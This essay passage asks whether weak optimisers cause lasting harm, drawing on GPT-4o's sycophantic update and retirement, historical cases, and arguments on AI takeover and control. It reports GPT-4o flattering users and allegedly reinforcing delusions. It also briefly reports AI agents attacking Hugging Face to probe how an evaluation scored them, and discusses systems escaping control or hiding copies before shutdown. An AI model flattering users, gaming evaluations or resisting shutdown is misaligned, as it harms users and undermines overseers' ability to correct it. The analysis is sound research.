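OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a few days' delay could affect a great many conversations. But few people had time to build habits around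 the update, and OpenAI still had the old version.

Removing the whole model was harder. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from most users without notice. Users began protesting within hours, and OpenAI restored the model within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got it back.

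### What the users said

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o in practical ways. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. About 27% described being emotionally attached to it. People wrote that it comforted them without judging them, and some credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression. Several had given it a name and grieved for it as they would for a friend.

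Many also objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced", although there were only 31 of these. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai cautions that the posts came from just 381 accounts and that people may exaggerate their feelings in public.

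A larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), followed the campaign for eight months. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Only 2% of the posts that GPT-4o mini could interpret were mainly about finding an alternative. Wu also searched by the campaign's hashtag, so neither study can show what ordinary users thought or how many people GPT-4o had harmed.

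The users' testimony is still evidence. A user can judge better than the company whether a chatbot made a lonely evening easier. They may be less able to judge whether it also made them lonelier over six months, because they would have to compare those months with how they would have lived without it.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o but limited its use. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This was a form of damping. It applied to the conversations where flattery could do the most damage, but some users valued those conversations most, and the campaign objected.

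On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates demand, since most people used ChatGPT for free and could not choose the model. About 20,000 people signed an online petition to keep it, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that software developers can still use GPT-4o through the company's programming interface.

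### What the lawsuits allege

Other users and their families say the model did serious harm. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated proceeding in California, and that Florida had become the first American state to sue it. Complaints filed in November 2025 allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event.

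In one case, a Canadian mother alleges that ChatGPT affirmed her daughter's suicidal thoughts over 18 months instead of directing her to help. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports another case, in which a man with bipolar disorder claims that GPT-4o reinforced a delusion during a manic episode, although he had repeatedly told it he was taking medication for the condition. He survived a suicide attempt.

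These are allegations in complaints, not court findings. OpenAI has admitted only that the April update could validate doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and that its tests missed this. The update was in full use for only a few days, so it can explain very little of what allegedly happened over 18 months. To win on those claims, the families would have to show that the ordinary version of the model was dangerous and contributed to each injury or death.

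### Whether the users delayed the correction or improved it

The campaign delayed the removal of GPT-4o by 190 days, counted from OpenAI's first attempt to its final one. Whether it delayed a correction depends on how harmful the ordinary model was, which the lawsuits may help to settle. If the families are right, some people remained exposed for six months because others were attached to the model. If not, OpenAI's first attempt mainly took a useful product away from people who relied on it.

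OpenAI says it also learned from the protest that some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It says this feedback directly shaped the next two versions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style. Companies have a reason to say that they listened, but OpenAI did add the new settings, and it gave users two weeks' notice before the second removal.

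A thumbs-up could not have provided this information, because it records only that somebody liked a reply, and a flattered user and a well-advised one may both press the button. The posts gave reasons, and OpenAI could respond to some of them without keeping the model. For example, it could offer warmth as a setting in a replacement trained not to endorse delusions. But a new setting could not fully replace the particular companion that some people valued.

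But users' posts could miss harm, just as the ratings had. They came from people who were pleased with the model and well enough to campaign for it. If OpenAI had treated the protest as a measure of whether GPT-4o was safe, it would have repeated the mistake it made in April. A better test would have moved randomly chosen volunteers to the new model and, over several months, compared their sleep, friendships and mood with those of volunteers who stayed on GPT-4o.

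Defenders in the older cases also had useful knowledge. Danish pig farmers were right to expect trouble with newly weaned piglets, and advisers could help them with better housing and later weaning. Kehoe's measurements of lead in people were often sound, but he was wrong about what was natural. His error lasted because few scientists outside his laboratory had the money or equipment to check it. In the Robodebt case, the department held the most important information, and the Ombudsman could not see all of it.

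The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Robodebt lasted about three years after public criticism began, but about five after the government's own lawyers raised doubts. The table below counts from the first prominent warning or public criticism. For GPT-4o, it counts from 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update, although it is still disputed whether the ordinary model was harmful.

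| | Leaded petrol | Growth-promoting antibiotics | Robodebt | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the process pursued | Sales of more powerful fuel | Cheaper meat | A$1.7 billion in savings | Users' approval |
| First warning | Factory deaths, October 1924 | Swann report, November 1969 | Public criticism, late 2016 | Flattering update, April 2025 |
| Main defenders | Additive makers and refiners | Farmers and drug companies | Officials with a savings target | Attached users |
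| How they defended it | Paid for research, went to court, bribed officials | Demanded proof, lobbied Congress, went to court | Left rulings unappealed, misled other officials | Posts and a petition |
| What ended it | Catalytic converters, then regulation | EU law; an agreement between the FDA and drug companies | A court case | The company's decision, after it offered substitutes |
| Time from warning to end | 71 years in the US, almost 97 worldwide | 36 years in the EU, 47 in the US | About 3 years | 3 days to start withdrawing the update, nearly 10 months to retire the model |

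## Whether low capability secures any of the three

Neither the fuel market nor the pursuit of approval ratings has a model of the people overseeing it. Yet OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update to GPT-4o within three days, while leaded petrol was sold somewhere in the world for almost a century. Both processes had low capability, so low capability cannot explain why one harm took so much longer to correct. It also doesn't determine how far a harm spreads or how soon people notice it, because harms from processes that do not plan can fall in any of the eight rows of the three-number model's table.

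| Bounded | Visible | Correctable | Case | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Crash of 6 May 2010 | Prices recovered within about 20 minutes, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. |
| yes | yes | no | Knight Capital | Staff saw the trades at once and stopped them in 45 minutes, but the money was gone. |
| yes | no | yes | Health-risk score | The number of places limited a harm that the bills concealed, and a new training target removed most of it in a trial. |
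| yes | no | no | Northern cod | Some cod survived, but catch rates hid the decline and the stock stayed low for decades. |
| no | yes | yes | Slammer | It infected over 90% of vulnerable machines, but it was obvious and destroyed no files. |
| no | yes | no | Antibiotic resistance | Laboratories can measure it, but in Britain it outlasted a 98% cut in the use of one drug. |
| no | no | yes | CFCs | Sales grew for over 40 years before anyone saw the danger, but the ozone layer can rebuild itself. |
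| no | no | no | Chytrid fungus | It spread unidentified across a huge range of hosts, and extinct species will not return. |

Klinke and Renn warned that some combinations of their criteria might be possible in theory but have few or no real examples. Each row here has at least one plausible example, so a weak process that is bounded and visible, for instance, may or may not be correctable. But the placement of several examples is open to dispute.

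### Disputed placings

Knight Capital's losses were bounded relative to the market, but not relative to the firm's own money. The faulty orders affected 154 stocks. Knight lost $10 million a minute, and nothing limited the loss until staff stopped the program. At that rate, a full trading day of six and a half hours would have cost about $4 billion, and losing $460 million nearly bankrupted the firm.

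An ordinary software error caused Knight's losses, so the case also lacks an optimiser. Robodebt, in which a department pursued a savings target, could replace it. Newspapers were criticising the scheme within about 18 months, and the government later refunded the money, but refunds could not undo the suicides. A court case stopped the scheme before it had pursued everyone it could have, so the limit on its harm also came from outside the scheme.

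The bound on the harm to northern cod is doubtful for a similar reason. Cod gathered in dense shoals as they became scarcer, so the last fish may have been almost as profitable to catch as the first. The stock survived partly because Canada closed the fishery.

Drug resistance belongs in different rows in different places. In London, fewer than half the samples of *E. coli* resisted sulphonamides, but nobody has identified anything that would keep the share below half. Chloroquine resistance in Malawi almost disappeared within about ten years of the country giving up the drug, so it belongs in the same row as Slammer.

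### How the deadline and the observer change the answer

CFCs went on sale around 1930, and nobody reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica until 1985. With a deadline of 50 years from first sale, people would have neither noticed nor repaired the damage in time. With 60 years, they would have noticed it but not repaired it. With 140 years, they should do both, since scientists expect Antarctic ozone to recover by about 2066. No single deadline puts CFCs in the row for harms that are hidden but correctable.

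This is true of most harms, because people usually have to notice a harm before they can repair it. The placing makes sense only if noticing and repair have separate deadlines, the first counted from the start of the harm and the second from the start of the response. CFCs went 44 years without a warning, and the repair will take about 79 years from the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

Allowing 79 years for repair makes the classification of northern cod harder to justify, because the stock is probably in Canada's Healthy Zone only 34 years after the closure. One reason to treat the two cases differently is that chemists can calculate how quickly chlorine will leave the atmosphere, while the cod's recovery also depended on water temperature and the supply of capelin. Another is that the spawning stock is still smaller than the catch of 1968 alone. If these reasons are unconvincing, the patients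 whom the health-risk score had already passed over can fill the row instead. The number of places limited their loss, they could not see it, and a better score will not undo years of poor care.

The answer can also differ between the people affected. After the 2010 crash, only the sellers whose trades the exchanges cancelled got their losses back. Inshore fishermen noticed the shortage of cod years before the government acted, but they did not set the quotas, so the harm was not yet visible to anyone able to stop it. Similarly, a company may be right that it can see and correct its own losses but wrong to assume the same of its customers' losses.

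### What cases that went wrong can establish

People investigated most of these cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases cannot show how often weak processes cause lasting harm. Even one such harm, though, is enough to show that low capability does not rule it out.

Suppose 10,000 weak processes cause some harm over a decade, and people quickly contain and repair the harm from all but ten. Researchers will write about those ten. If people failed to contain the harm from half of the 10,000, researchers would still write about the most striking cases, and a table of eight cases could look the same.

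The table is also biased in the opposite direction. It includes hidden harms only if somebody eventually discovered them, so it may make the harms of weak processes look easier to detect than they are.

Measuring the frequency would require a list of cases drawn up before anyone knew the results. For example, researchers could take every scoring system that hospitals bought in one year, follow them all for ten years and record which ones caused harm, when somebody noticed and what the repair cost. Until somebody does this, the table does not rule out Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions can contain most accidents.

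### Ngo on what opposition demands

Low capability could still make lasting harm much less likely. Ngo argued this in reply to the scenario in which society loses control to systems that pursue easily measured goals. In one part of that scenario, police use AI that lowers complaints by hiding failures and manipulating the public.

Ngo asked how a narrow system could keep doing this. It would have to stop surveys and studies from revealing the truth while researchers, journalists and voters kept trying new ways to find out. Trial and error would work poorly, because a system experimenting with extortion, for example, might have to wait months to learn whether a method led to an arrest. He concluded that pushing a measured target to an extreme against creative human opposition requires reasoning roughly as powerful and general as a person's.

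He also argued that a system general enough to overcome this opposition should be easier to train towards vague goals, such as preventing crime, rather than measurable ones, such as reducing complaints. If it still learned the wrong goal and resisted correction, it would be a capable system that had escaped control, which is a different danger.

Ngo made an exception for emotional manipulation. Many people can provide feedback on it, influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes so slowly that old data remain useful. A system can therefore learn to manipulate people by trial and error, without general reasoning. A video feed that learns what keeps people watching has all three advantages, and so does training a chatbot on users' approval of its replies.

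The argument is convincing when the people opposing a harm keep changing their methods. When they repeat the same check, selection can defeat it without any reasoning, as happened when malaria parasites evolved to evade rapid tests. Many harms also continue without being pushed to an extreme. For example, an ordinary refiner could add lead to petrol for decades without deceiving anyone.

People can also supply the reasoning that a weak process lacks. The fuel market had little capability, but Ethyl's managers, lawyers and medical adviser could plan, and they used that ability to protect a product that paid them.

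### Yudkowsky on the limits of selection

If selection continued for long enough outside biology, it might build complicated ways of defeating people, much as it built eyes and immune systems. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, explains why this is harder than it sounds. He uses a formula known as Price's equation:

change in the average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

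Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half a population has a trait, and these individuals leave 3% more offspring than the rest. If having the trait counts as 1 and lacking it as 0, the covariance between the trait and relative fitness is about 0.0074, so the share with the trait rises from 50% to 50.74% in a generation. Yudkowsky estimates that a new gene with this advantage would take 768 generations to spread. Only then can selection reliably favour a second gene that depends on the first.

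Such small gains add up only if offspring inherit them accurately. DNA is copied with about one error per 100 million letters in each generation, so a gain can last for millions of generations. A company may set up another, but the new firm cannot copy the senior staff who give the original much of its character.

For example, suppose selection raises some average trait of firms by 1 point each generation, but the next generation keeps half of the total gain so far. The gain is 0.5 points after one generation and 0.75 after two, and it never reaches 1. If each generation kept 99% of the gain, it could approach 99 points.

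Yudkowsky argues that selection produces complex adaptations only when there is substantial variation in both traits and reproduction, a lasting link between the two, accurate inheritance and frequent births, all continuing over many generations. Corporations fall far short of these conditions. Bankruptcy removes some bad firms, but human designers produce most of the survivors' complex features.

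The conditions also suggest a precaution for machines that copy themselves. The Foresight Institute, which studies nanotechnology, proposed encrypting their instructions so that a single copying error would scramble the whole set. A damaged copy would then probably fail, instead of working slightly differently and giving selection a variant to act on.

Yudkowsky's argument implies that a market is unlikely to evolve a complicated strategy without human help, but it applies less to simple changes. A commenter on the essay imagined self-copying machines with a circuit that eventually stops them from replicating. One mutation that disabled the circuit could start unlimited growth without further adaptation. The malaria parasites that evade rapid tests likewise lost genes rather than evolving new ones.

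His account of firms also supports the objection to Ngo. If people design most of what a company does, a market contains a lot of planning even though no one plans the market as a whole.

### The domestication argument

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, replies to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition will expose AI systems to natural selection and favour systems that are selfish and seek dominance. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the minimum conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding, in which people control the selection, meets them too, and it has produced meek, obedient animals.

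They distinguish domesticated from wild animals by asking who controls reproduction. AI systems are so far domesticated by this test, because companies decide which ones to develop, release and discard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. If developers reject systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, those traits become a disadvantage.

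Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to show that competition can reward safety rather than danger. Passengers value safety, so airlines compete on it and investigate accidents thoroughly. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, though some early critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Regulation and better engineering helped in both industries.

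In both industries, a serious failure is also hard to miss, and investigators can usually trace it to its source. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and even its designers understand little of how it works inside.

They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal software. Animals can escape and breed without supervision, and an AI system that copied itself without human control would be similar. People can also breed something dangerous by mistake, as farmers who knew nothing of molecular biology sometimes did when they produced poisonous potatoes from edible ones.

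The argument's main weakness as support for the claim about weak optimisers is that people can deliberately select only for traits they notice. Darwin described an intermediate case, unconscious selection, in which people unintentionally change a population by favouring some individuals. Farmers did something similar when their weeding made barnyard grass look like rice. OpenAI controlled which versions of GPT-4o it trained and released, but its use of approval ratings still favoured flattery. That control let the company quickly restore an earlier version once it saw the problem, but had not helped it see the problem before release.

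### Grace's comparison with corporations

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, offers a broader reason to doubt arguments for catastrophe. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she restates the usual argument with "corporations" in place of advanced AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people value, and large firms can do things no individual can. If the usual argument is sound, corporations should eventually take control from humanity or destroy it.

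Corporations cause serious problems, but people generally manage to contain them. Grace concludes that the argument about AI needs to state how AI would differ. If corporations are safe because they consist of people, or because they lack intelligence or consistent goals, the argument has to show that the same protections won't apply to AI.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* lists several such protections. A corporation works no faster than the people in it, and they may refuse to do something that would kill them too. It faces other firms, governments and a public of comparable ability. A manager who commits a crime for the company may go to prison, while most of the profit goes to somebody else.

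*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace chose the wrong organisations. Governments are the most powerful ones, and they have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them. Corporations in that position might have behaved as badly. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work answers her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

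Her comparison does not show that weak optimisers are less dangerous than firms, even though the people in firms can plan and weak optimisers cannot. Firms have not destroyed humanity, but the protections Arbital describes come from the people in and around them, such as employees who might refuse to cooperate and managers who fear prison. The chytrid fungus has no such people, so it lacks these protections.

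Human extinction is also a very high threshold. Leaded petrol never came near it but still did irreversible harm. The record of corporations is some evidence against the worst outcomes, but not that the harm will be small or reversible.

### Christiano on trial and error

The scenario that Ngo criticised comes from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). In it, machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to pursue. A campaign can use trial and error to learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to learn whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because that can't be measured quickly.

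At first, people notice when a measure has stopped reflecting what they want, and they improve it or restrict how others can pursue it. As society grows more complex, managing these repairs also takes trial and error, so the repairs too come to serve something easy to measure. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people would really be getting richer for a while and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the changes were good.

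He also suggests that large attempts at reform would meet resistance from millions of optimisers with simple goals. Ngo replied that these would mostly cancel one another out. That is right if they push in unrelated directions. If a million processes each push one unit for or against a reform at random, the net push is typically about 1,000 units. But if 505,000 push against it and 495,000 push for it, the net push is 10,000 units. A small shared interest can therefore outweigh the random differences. For example, refiners that sold leaded petrol competed with one another for drivers, but a ban on it threatened them all.

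Part of Christiano's scenario concerns more capable systems. When Ngo questioned him, he said he meant systems that understand what they are doing, but that people do not understand and so choose by trial and error. He also thought that Facebook's feed steers society towards political polarisation only in the sense that a toaster steers the world towards more toast. If polarisation is an accidental side effect, it need not grow as the company gets better at pursuing its target.

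This gives premise 2 limited support. Christiano thought that routine experiments, in which a company shows people different versions of a product and keeps the one that scores best, come much closer to steering society. Running more of them, on more people and for longer, would push society further towards whatever the company measures.

Christiano's essay also explains how handling small failures well could leave people unprepared for a large one. If engineers deal promptly with every small fault, people may never see a medium-sized failure that would justify expensive precautions. The same difficulty arises with weak processes whose harm stays small only because people keep responding.

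### Critch on processes that outlast their parts

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed a related idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter which people, companies or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one member, the others keep going and the distracted person catches up. Different people can also take turns leading without changing the destination.

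Keeping one person away from the restaurant may be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere. Critch applies the same reasoning to AI. Shutting down one dangerous company or system may achieve little if competitors will take its place, so people may also need to change the conditions under which all of them compete.

He illustrates this with a fictional story about companies that use AI to automate management. Rivals have to follow or fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and need fewer people, until they exhaust resources that humans need to survive. In a second version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original the companies stop using banks. All three end the same way, because competition keeps favouring faster production.

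In the story, the legal system struggles to act against the companies because they supply cheap goods and competition law deals mainly with harm to consumers. By the time some people want to shut the companies down, others depend on them to survive. Those who depend on them protect the process, even though many people fear it.

The three versions illustrate the idea, but they are not evidence that the ending is likely, and the AI in them is highly capable. But competitive pressure can work without high capability, and real markets recovered in this way from early restrictions on growth promoters and CFCs. The Montreal Protocol worked better because it restricted production across the industry, so producers could not escape it by finding a new use for the same gas.

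Critch thinks it is useful both to make individual AI systems safer and to reduce competitive pressure. His argument gives some reason to doubt that people can correct a weak process by finding and removing one responsible party. But it also suggests that changing a common rule might work, because that can affect every competitor at once.

### What low capability removes and what it leaves

Low capability removes some ways for a process to defeat people, but leaves others.

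| Property | What a weak optimiser cannot do | What can still make the property fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Plan a way around a limit | Copying, wide use, tight connections, and selection for variants that ignore a limit |
| Visible | Hide evidence deliberately | Long delays, small losses to many people, poor measurements, and selection for variants that a check misses |
| Correctable | Prepare for an attempt to stop it | Permanent damage, hysteresis, competitors, and people who defend it |

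Low capability does not guarantee that harms are bounded, but it can make an existing limit more dependable. Grace describes a system made entirely of fixed rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not search for a new method in situations its rules did not cover.

Low capability helps if somebody has already built a limit on the harm and maintains it. It does not help when the limit is missing, as with Slammer, or when people remove it by accident, as they did by using leaky vaccines against Marek's disease. Nor does it stop a company from installing the same faulty scoring program in hundreds of hospitals.

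Low capability does not guarantee that harms will be visible either, but it helps more here, because a weak process cannot prepare for a new check. Christiano similarly argues that attempts to suppress influence-seeking systems depend on understanding something those systems do not. People keep that advantage over a weak process if they think of the right check.

But most of the large hidden harms went unnoticed without any concealment. HIV took years to make people ill, and the cod fleet's catch rate did not reflect the size of the stock. The lack of intention may even make some harms harder to investigate. Separate pricing programs, for example, leave no evidence of a plan.

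Systems that can plan create a different problem, because they can investigate how they are tested in ways that a weak process could not. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the same month that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how an evaluation scored them.

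Low capability helps with correction mainly by making a process easier to stop. A weak process will not hide a spare copy in anticipation of being switched off, or pretend to have stopped. An off switch that reaches every copy should therefore work, as the emergency message did at Xerox, but a market has no such switch.

Whether people can restore what the process changed depends mostly on what was damaged, and hardly at all on how capable the process was. For example, the extinctions the fungus caused would be no more permanent if it had been more intelligent.

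People who benefit from a process can also resist efforts to stop it and conceal its harms, as the defenders of leaded petrol and Robodebt did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control over AI to remain mainly with people and organisations, but some of those people may want a harmful process to continue. The difficulty of stopping a weak optimiser therefore depends partly on how capable its defenders are.
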